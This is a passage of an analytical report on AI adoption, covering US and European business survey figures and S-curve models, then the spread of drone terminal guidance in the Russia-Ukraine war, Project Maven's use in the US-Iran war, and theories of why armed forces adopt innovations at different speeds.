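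The new series has risen steadily since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. Averaging four surveys at a time removes some of the noise. The average was 17.5 percent at the end of 2025, 19.9 percent 20 weeks later, and 23.9 percent after another 20 weeks. It rose 2.4 points in the first interval and 3.9 in the second.

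The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The list of examples also changed and now includes marketing, coding and pricing (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The share answering yes was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the second. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9 percent (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026), but nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. About a quarter of American firms with employees now report using AI, and any small change in the trend this autumn could be due to the wording.

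### Size, industry and business function

If break-even points depended only on size, adoption would start with the largest firms and move down steadily. Averages that Willison calculated from the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 fit this pattern only in part:

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
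| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

Large firms use more AI than small ones, but most of them still answered no or did not know, while nearly a quarter of the smallest firms said yes. Chatbot subscriptions would produce this pattern because their fixed cost is low enough for a firm with two employees, whereas a system that costs $1.8 million to build would not. The gap between large and small firms may exaggerate the effect of size, since a company with 5,000 employees has many more chances than a two-person firm to be using AI somewhere.

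Industry differences are at least as large. In spring 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Allen's figure for hotels and restaurants was 8 percent at the end of 2025. A threshold model can account for these differences if the benefit of AI varies by industry. Language models handle documents well, so a bookkeeping firm, which mainly produces documents, would benefit more than a restaurant.

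In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues used a longer version of the survey, conducted from November 2025 to February 2026, to find out where firms use AI. Of the firms that used it, 52 percent did so in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common uses. Fifty-seven percent of users had AI in no more than three of the 15 functions listed, and 66 percent used it only to help employees with tasks, not to take tasks over or create new ones. A firm can therefore count as an adopter long before AI has spread through its departments, and most adopters in the Census figures are at that early stage.

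### Why surveys disagree

Surveys of firms, workers and executives put AI adoption in American business at 18, 41 and 78 percent at the end of 2025. These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things.

| Who answered | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same firms | Share of employees who work at those firms | 32% |
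| Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives | Share of employees who work at firms that use AI | 78% |

The executive survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, is the American part of *Firm Data on AI*, a four-country study by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). They describe the result as 78 percent of firms, but Allen explains that this figure gives large employers more weight. Counting each firm in the sample equally lowers it to 69 percent. That is still far above the Census figure, partly because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up only 38 percent of the executive sample but 95 percent of American firms.

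Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. A paper by Bonney and colleagues from a month later casts doubt on this. When they weighted the Census answers by employment, the rate rose only from 18 to 32 percent, which explains 14 points of the 60-point gap between the firm and executive surveys.

Differences between the questions probably explain much of the rest. Executives chose from a list of AI technologies that included text generation, robotics and "other", which can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Census respondents had to think of an example from the past two weeks. Allen suggests that they may also leave out minor uses, because the survey originally asked only about production. About 10 or 11 percent of Census respondents said in late 2025 that they didn't know what their colleagues used, but even if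 all of their firms used AI, the unweighted Census rate would have been only about 29 percent. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

A comparison with the worker survey suggests that the Census figures are too low. The Bureau also asked firms whether their employees had used AI for any work task in the past six months. The firms that said yes employed 41 percent of workers. In the worker survey, 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for their job. Both figures could be right only if almost every employee of those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. It is much more likely that many firms answered no while some of their staff were using chatbots. Workers could also overstate their use, but only a large overstatement would make the two surveys consistent.

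About 10 percent of the businesses contacted answered the longer Census survey. This could bias the results if firms interested in AI were more willing to answer.

Spending records don't rely on people's memory. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, counts how many of its customers pay an AI company. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did in September 2026. This count understates AI use among Ramp's customers because it leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. But those customers may be keener on new software than most businesses, so the figure could overstate use in the country as a whole.

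Surveys disagree in Germany as well as in the United States. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a release from the German statistics office, puts AI use at 37 percent of firms with at least ten employees, up from 26 percent in 2025. When Yotzov and colleagues surveyed German executives in January 2026, the figure was 65 percent.

Adoption rates can also be high when use is very light. In the worker survey, 12 percent of people used generative AI every day. Executives in the four countries used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Hours of use or the share of tasks done with AI would better measure how far it has changed business, but no official series tracks them every two weeks.

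### Chatbots and narrow systems in the same figure

None of these headline rates measures the spread of narrow systems separately. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) defines AI to include machine vision, predictive analytics, voice recognition and language processing. It therefore counts a bank that has scored card payments with a neural network since the 1990s and a florist who used a chatbot last week to write a slogan as one adopter each.

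*AI Adoption in America* (2023) used a survey of 850,000 American firms from 2018, before general-purpose models became popular. The survey covered five technologies: guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, language processing and voice recognition. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them, though most very large firms did. The Census series put AI use at 3.7 percent in 2023, but its questions were different, so the two figures don't show that adoption fell.

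European figures are more consistent over time. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, AI use was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). A single Bass curve with fixed p and q would not normally stay nearly flat around 8 percent and then rise so sharply. The most likely explanation is that the series combines narrow systems, which were spreading slowly, with chatbots, which arrived at the end of 2022 and spread fast.

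Yotzov and colleagues come closest to separating narrow systems from general-purpose models. Across their four countries, 69 percent of firms used some form of AI and 41 percent used language models to generate text, so 28 percent used AI but didn't generate text with language models. Some of those firms made pictures with general-purpose models, so fewer than 28 percent relied on narrow systems alone. About 30 percent of all firms used machine learning to process data, 20 percent used it to process images, 9 percent used robotics and 3 percent used autonomous vehicles. The image-processing figure is hard to interpret because general-purpose models can now read images too.

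### Why an early curve hides its ceiling

Suppose one ignored this problem and used the Census series to predict how many firms will eventually adopt AI. The simplest S-curve, called a logistic curve, has the equation

dF/dt = rF(1 − F/K)

Here F is the share of all firms using AI, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When F is small compared with K, the last factor is close to 1, and growth depends almost entirely on r. Early data therefore contain very little information about K.

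Both curves in the table are fitted to the averages for late 2025 and autumn 2026. The curve with a ceiling of 40 percent has r = 0.84 a year, and the one with a ceiling of 90 percent has r = 0.52 a year.

| | Census average | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| April 2026 | 19.9% | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| September 2026 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
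| September 2027 | – | 31% | 34% |
| September 2031 | – | 40% | 75% |

In April 2026, the curves are only 0.2 points apart, although the first has already passed its fastest growth and the second is still speeding up. By 2031, they differ by 35 points. Single surveys vary by much more than the 2026 gap. The Census rate, for example, fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February 2026, then recovered.

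The actual average for April was below both curves, because growth sped up more during the year than either allows. This is slight evidence against the low ceiling, but it could equally mean that better products in the summer of 2026 changed r or raised the ceiling, K. K rises when a system gets cheaper or can do more. It also rose in November 2025, when the Census Bureau began to count uses outside production.

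The ceiling on adoption may be close to 100 percent in some industries. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) puts use at 96 percent in the industry group covering publishing and information technology services. This figure is a poor guide to the ceiling for restaurants, or for a narrow system that only some firms could use.

### Three explanations for one curve

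Even a complete S-curve would not reveal why firms adopted. Take a logistic curve with r = 0.4 and a ceiling of 100 percent. Three different processes can produce it exactly:

- Firms copy one another, as in a Bass model with q = 0.4 and hardly any outside influence.
- Firms ignore one another, but the cost of the system falls by 20 percent a year. The logarithms of their break-even costs follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution, with half the firms between 54 and 185 percent of the median.
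- Every firm already uses one of two systems, and the newer one grows 64 percent a year while the older one grows 10 percent.

A government that wanted to speed up adoption would need to know which process was driving it. Publicising successful cases would help only in the first. A subsidy would work better in the second, and in the third there are no non-users to persuade.

Researchers can separate the explanations by studying cases where one cause changes and the others do not. If the price of a system stays the same for two years, adoption should stop in a pure threshold model but continue in the Bass model. If firms adopt soon after their suppliers or neighbours do, at a constant price, they are probably learning from them or competing with them. The Census data on size and industry show that firms differ in ways the basic Bass model ignores, but those data can't rule out imitation. Profitability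 and imitation probably both drive adoption, since a firm is more likely to check whether a system would be profitable after it hears that a competitor has bought one.

If increasing returns let early luck decide the winner, similar markets should settle on different systems, and a leader with a large head start should be very hard to overtake. The market for general-purpose models has not behaved this way so far. In Ramp's data, OpenAI took a large early lead in 2023 and kept growing through most of 2025, then levelled off. Anthropic's growth accelerated in early 2026, and by October more businesses were paying it than any other AI company in the index. Businesses can pay for two models at once and move work between them, so an early lead gives little protection. However, both companies sell large neural networks trained by deep learning, so the change in leader does not show whether the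 industry is locked into deep learning itself.

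## Which narrow systems have spread in war?

Nobody publishes a count of AI use in armies comparable to the surveys that statistics offices run on firms. The evidence comes from procurement figures, interviews and press reports, and many of the people interviewed make or buy the systems they describe. The two best-documented systems are terminal guidance and the Maven Smart System. Terminal guidance, which both Russia and Ukraine use, steers a drone over the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. It gave armies a cheap way to deal with radio jamming. The Maven Smart System, a product of the American programme Project Maven, helps commanders find and process targets. It made targeting much faster, but that did not bring the United States success in its war with Iran.

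### Steering the last 500 metres

Ukraine first used terminal guidance widely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera. Most FPV attack drones carry explosives and blow up on impact. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. The software drew a red square around the truck and took over the flying, with one algorithm tracking the truck and another controlling the drone.

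NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a later test outside Kyiv, in which the pilot selected a car on a dirt road and let go of the control stick. The company's onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which is 18 seconds of flight at 100 km/h.

The software has a very small task, which is to keep one object in view and fly towards it. The pilot has already decided that the truck belongs to the enemy and is worth attacking. Some products also recognise vehicles and point them out to the pilot, but that is a separate, harder function.

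### Why jamming creates demand

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies that drones use, which drowns out the pilot's commands or the satellite signals used for navigation. According to CSIS, Russian forces place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary FPV drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. A drone that locks onto the target from 500 metres away does so outside the jammed area, and can then fly the rest of the way without the pilot.

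Terminal guidance also helps where nobody is jamming. Hills and buildings can block the radio link. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 metres in two seconds. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, whereas soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and little time to train them, so the shorter training may be as valuable as the protection from jamming.

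### Small models on cheap chips

An FPV drone usually makes only one flight, so the army has to buy a new onboard computer for each attack, whereas the camera system in the bakery example would have checked ingredients for years. Only the software is a fixed cost. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module (a camera, a small computer board and the software) at $50 to $100. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that most developers use the Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer popular with hobbyists. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russian systems run on the same board or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

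These boards can't run a large model, and a drone can't rely on a model in a distant data centre because jamming may cut the connection. A more powerful computer would cost more, and its weight and power use would reduce the drone's range or the explosives it could carry. Ukrainian firms therefore train small models on small sets of images and update them often. A team at Ukraine's defence ministry found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, analysed drone video more accurately than a single model for all footage.

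Small hardware still reduces accuracy. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the best object-detection models for small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Terminal guidance can tolerate this loss better than most tasks because a person has already found the target.

### What a hit costs

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures come from interviews with people at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. CSIS gives no count of flights, and some of the companies sell the technology. The units that received the navigation modules first may also have had better pilots, and skilled pilots reach 30–50 percent without AI.

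The incentive to buy a module is nonetheless easy to see. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 percent of the time. Each hit then costs 500/0.15, or about $3,333. If a module costing m dollars raises the success rate to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls as long as

(500 + m)/0.75 < 500/0.15

This holds for any price below $2,000. The table compares four cases.

| | Success rate | Cost of each drone | Cost per hit |
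|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no module | 15% | $500 | $3,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | 40% | $500 | $1,250 |
| $100 module | 75% | $600 | $800 |
| $2,000 module | 75% | $2,500 | $3,333 |

For a skilled pilot, the module is worth buying only below about $440, which is still several times the price that CSIS reports.

The module would still be worth buying even if the people interviewed were far too optimistic. It adds $100 to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate by more than a fifth, from 15 percent to just over 18. A guided hit may also do less damage than a pilot's best shot. CSIS notes that the software will usually bring a drone to a tank but not to the tank's weakest point. If guided hits were only half as likely to destroy the target, each would count as half a hit, and the cost per hit would rise from $800 to $1,600, still less than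 half the $3,333 it costs without the module.

When an army buys millions of drones, the defence ministry can spread the cost of developing one software system across a large part of them, so development adds little to the cost of each drone. Ukraine's forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as the year before (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). At a saving of $2,533 per hit, a $2 million development cost would be recovered after about 790 hits.

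The calculation leaves out the work of fitting a module to each new type of drone, which took one supplier from several weeks to a month. It also leaves out the benefit of needing fewer flights, which means less work for scarce pilots and fewer chances for the enemy to find them. A hit takes nearly seven flights on average at a 15 percent success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75 percent.

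### From a trial order to regular use

Russia was first to field this kind of software, on a larger attack drone called the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023. The software did not always work. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. That year it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built.

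In June 2025, ISW judged that neither side had yet used such drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing them for almost two years called the technology "raw", saying that it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away.

Use then seems to have grown quickly. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use on FPV drones began in 2025. In spring 2026, Ukraine began using the software on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attacked supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. ISW's judgement and Axe's account are compatible if most of the growth came in the second half of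 2025.

Nobody has published the share of drones that carried terminal guidance in 2026. It must be well above half a percent, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is closer to a tenth or a half. "Dozens of units" could be a small part of an army that receives millions of drones a year. Steckler wrote in August that many FPV drones now use AI to improve their chances, but most are still only as effective as their pilots.

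It is also unclear how far the soldiers who use the drones chose them. Ukraine has a state marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where combat units pick the equipment they want and a government agency pays. This resembles the selection by buyers described at the start of the report, and these buyers learn within minutes whether a product works. But the marketplace delivered only about 200,000 drones in 2025, while the agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers. The marketplace may matter more as spending grows. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that the agency's drone contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice as much as a year earlier.

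### A cable instead of software

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio noise does not affect them. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades. The drone needs no AI, and the pilot controls it until impact and can break off if the target turns out to be a decoy.

Russia began using fibre-optic drones to serious effect in mid-2024, while developers on both sides were struggling with machine vision. In 2025, a Ukrainian company commander said fibre-optic drones were the current priority, according to ISW.

 

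Deliveries of fibre-optic drones have kept growing. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that Ukraine delivered that share in under four months of 2026, at least 2.7 times the 2025 rate. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, calls the rapid deployment of these drones a defining trend of the 2025 FPV market.

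The cost-per-hit calculation also applies to cable. Raising the success rate of a $500 drone from 15 to 75 percent would be worth up to $2,000 per drone, whether a chip or a spool of cable made the difference. Jamming selects for drones that can operate without a radio link, and both onboard intelligence and cable make that possible.

A drone guided by cable has to carry the spool, the cable can snag or break, and the prices of key components have swung sharply. But a cable works from launch, whereas terminal guidance helps only after the pilot has found a target. Terminal guidance has the advantage over long distances, because no small drone could trail a cable for 150 miles. These different limits may be why both methods have kept spreading.

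### Countermeasures

Terminal guidance is most useful against jammers placed close to the target. According to ISW, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead. Pilots could lose contact soon after launch, before they had a target to lock onto. One widely used Ukrainian system now has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone is through the jammed area.

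Both armies also try to fool the software with camouflage, inflatable tanks and false gun positions. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them so the planes would no longer match the images stored in a drone. Developers respond by retraining their models on recent footage. Because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to slow imitation.

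Drones have created demand for other narrow systems. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and machine learning to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. A station costs about $500, far less than a radar, and gives off no signal that Russia could detect. The network covered about 20,000 square kilometres, or 3 percent of Ukraine, when CSIS studied it. Zvook's team needed about a week to collect enough recordings to recognise a new type of drone.

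An advantage in this contest can disappear within months. In July 2026, Axe suggested that AI-assisted middle-strike drones might prove decisive. By December, a Ukrainian officer cited by Kryzhanivska said that light mid-range drones, with warheads of up to 5 kg, could no longer disrupt supplies. A drone maker may have only a few months to recover the cost of a system, compared with the five years a civilian buyer may have. The shorter period favours cheap products that are easy to change.

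### Assistance and full autonomy

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Terminal guidance does not meet this definition, because a person selects the target. The table shows which tasks are done by people and which are automated on different drones.

| | Most of the route | Choice of target | Final approach |
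|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone | Partly software | Planners, before launch | Mainly pilot |
| Fully autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Software |

As CSIS described it, the Lyutyi divides the work between pilot and software in almost the opposite way to a guided FPV drone. Long-range drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and software can navigate by comparing the view below with stored satellite images. In both cases, armies automated the part of the flight that pilots found hardest.

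Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. After more than a dozen interviews in spring 2026, Euromaidan Press concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. But a year earlier, ISW had cited reports that Russia was testing a drone that selected its own targets and could strike them without human approval. Kryzhanivska also reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets on their own. Most likely, such weapons exist but are not yet reliable enough for general use. No public record shows how often they select the correct target.

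Choosing a target is much harder for software than following one, because it must distinguish a working tank from a wreck and a soldier from a civilian. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. One German developer said its model identified Russian equipment with over 80 percent certainty. A model's confidence can differ from its accuracy, but an error rate near 20 percent would be alarming in a weapon that needs no approval to fire.

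Some sceptics question how much of the drones' success in this war is due to AI. Steckler attributes the strength of FPV drones to their low price, ease of production and manoeuvrability. Ukraine was already building nearly 2 million drones a year when almost none had AI, and fibre-optic drones resist jamming without it. The successes of middle-strike drones in 2026 could be due as much to their range as to their software. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing drones with and without AI guidance, flown by the same units against similar targets. The interviews by CSIS come closest to such a comparison, and ISW's criticisms of the technology are now a year and a half old. Terminal guidance has probably made drones considerably more effective, but cheap drones had already transformed the battlefield before it arrived.

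### Project Maven

The US military began developing Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more imagery than they could watch. It originally used computer vision to pick out objects such as vehicles and buildings. The current Maven Smart System, built around software from Palantir, combines images with other intelligence and data so that commanders can identify targets and decide what to strike.

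More recently, the military added the general-purpose model Claude. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, who said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The official said the number rose to 5,000 with Claude streamlining the operators' work. The agency has a stake in the system, and the figures don't separate Claude's contribution from the effects of extra staff or the urgency of war.

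Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A Pentagon official explained the growth by saying that everyone wants the system once they see its power. But in March the deputy defence secretary had also ordered officials to make Maven a formal, permanent programme. User demand, a war and this order all encouraged adoption, so the number of users is weak evidence of how well Maven works.

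### Why more targets did not bring success

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping them do so.

That is an average of about 342 strikes a day. At 5,000 targets a day, Maven's operators could have processed the whole list in under three days. Even the earlier rate of 1,000 a day would have been enough, unless commanders rejected about two-thirds of the targets. So after the opening days, something other than processing must usually have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Speeding up one step has little effect when another is slower. Stanley himself questioned whether American supply chains could sustain such a campaign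 for months or years.

By July, the commander of US forces in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven was built to find targets and could not determine whether destroying them would make Iran give in. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was also a poor measure of success.

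Maven may still have been useful, since the war might have gone worse without it. A faster targeting system could also matter more against an enemy whose forces move constantly. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a large gain in one task did not produce a comparable gain in the war.

Speed can also make mistakes more likely. If 50 people review targets for ten hours a day, they have 30 minutes for each at 1,000 targets a day and six minutes at 5,000. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. US officials confirmed American involvement, according to media reports, and the strike reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so Maven's part in the error remains uncertain.

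One of the clearest differences between the two systems is how quickly their users get feedback. A drone team often learns within minutes whether its software hit the target, while a targeting staff may not learn for weeks that a building was a school, and may never learn it if nobody checks. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks, militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools are making things better or worse. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

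## Why do some armed forces adopt faster than others?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and now it can take as little as two weeks. In 2012, the US Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, to meet an urgent request. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, describes both cases. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, so a lack of money can't explain the delay. Ukraine is fighting for survival, and its drones are cheap enough to abandon if they fail, so approving them quickly is far less risky. But even rich navies in the same period have adopted the same invention at different speeds, and one theory is that much of the difference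 comes from how much each had to reorganise.

### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the spread of a military innovation by how much money and reorganisation it requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Reorganisation is harder if the innovation changes what an armed force regards as its main task or threatens the people with the highest status, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

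Adopting the aircraft carrier required both money and organisational change. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its officers were the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw carrier planes mainly as a way to spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and this changed naval warfare. Only wealthy states could afford carriers, and they also had to learn to launch and land aircraft at sea while coordinating with other ships, which is extremely difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Most countries didn't try, and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers, relied on the United States, or stopped competing at sea.

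The theory makes a different prediction for each combination of the two requirements. The examples are Horowitz's, except for the drone software.

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Almost anyone can adopt: guidance software for drones that units already fly | New organisations adopt, and successful old ones often don't: suicide bombing, which al-Qaeda took up and the Provisional IRA did not |
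| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt and move further ahead: nuclear weapons | Few adopt, and the rest look for a counter or an ally: carrier warfare |

Innovations that require major reorganisation can be dangerous for the leading power. When the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, made older ships obsolete in the early 20th century, Germany gained on Britain partly because it had no large fleet to replace.

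The ability to reorganise is hard to measure in advance. If an analyst decides that a navy lacked it because the navy failed, the theory cannot explain that failure. Horowitz acknowledges this risk of circular reasoning in arguments about military culture. A fair test would use features visible beforehand, such as an armed force's age, its research spending and how broadly it defines its task.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* applies the theory to two American projects. It describes Project Maven as fairly easy to adopt, because software that analyses drone video faster does not threaten anyone of high status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, was a greater threat to pilots. The Navy passed over an armed aircraft based on the X-47B and chose to fund a drone that refuels crewed jets. Maven's rapid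 growth since then fits the paper's argument, though it had other causes too.

### Two scenarios from 2018

Horowitz could not tell in 2018 whether military AI would come mainly from commercial technology or from secret military research, so he described both possibilities.

In the commercial scenario, military AI spreads quickly. Companies in many countries develop similar algorithms for profit, researchers publish their methods, and governments can buy or copy the results, so an early lead soon disappears. Since everyone's systems are about equally good, states try to win by having more of them or by using them better. Horowitz compares this to the late 19th-century rivalry in steel and chemicals, which involved many countries.

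In the military scenario, the most valuable systems, such as an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian equivalent. They may depend on classified information, expensive computing and protection against hacking and jamming, so rivals have to steal them or develop their own. The first state to adopt such a system keeps its lead for longer, and competition takes place mainly among the United States, China and Russia.

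### What Russian drones are made of

Russia is a good test case because Western governments have tried to cut off its supply of advanced electronics. If military AI depended on parts that only a few states could obtain, these sanctions should have badly hurt Russia's drones.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 foreign components found in Russian weapons. Of these, 705 came from unmanned aircraft and could support onboard AI. They included 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors, and most were ordinary commercial electronics. Companies based in the United States made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the 705 components.

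These shares show where the manufacturers are headquartered, not who sold the parts to Russia. CSIS identifies China as the main channel through which Western chips now arrive. The database also leaves out Russian-made parts, so it can't show how far Russia depends on imports. And a processor that could run AI may be used for something else. The count does show that Russia can obtain the hardware for narrow AI from the civilian market despite sanctions. It gets much of the software by adapting freely available Western and Chinese models.

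Drone exports also support the commercial scenario. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones and the expertise to build them. Russia modified the design, and according to 2026 reports, Iran has used Russian-made versions against the United Arab Emirates. The United States copied the Shahed too. Steckler reports that in summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the American version, and that the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition with 99.3 points out of 100.

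These are individual cases, and they are better evidence about cheap airframes than about AI. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, and the Ukrainian winner was steered through a fibre-optic cable. Chinese companies hold over 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones, but that too is better evidence about airframes than about AI.

The military scenario may still hold for larger systems. CSIS found that Kronshtadt, a Russian company closely linked to the state, had ambitious plans for decision support and drone swarms but struggled to field them at a meaningful scale. By contrast, Molniya, a drone that began as a volunteer project and initially cost about $300, comes standard with simple terminal guidance. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. So narrow AI for a single drone seems to be spreading as in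 the first scenario, while systems that coordinate many weapons remain difficult to build or copy.

### Is it better to invent or to spread?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overrate invention. In Steckler's summary, a state gains a transformative military advantage from its capacity to spread a technology, not merely from inventing it. Ding makes a similar case about industrial history. Germany led in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States gained more from the period's new technology because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who took machine tools into one industry after another.

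This might also apply to armies. Suppose one army invents a system that makes a unit 50 percent more effective, but gives it to only 5 percent of its units. Its average gain across all units is 2.5 percent. A rival that gives 60 percent of its units a cruder copy, which adds only 20 percent, gains 12 percent on average. The argument depends on the rival being able to make that copy, so it is strongest in Horowitz's commercial scenario. It is weak for something like the atomic bomb, where even a few examples gave the inventor enormous power.

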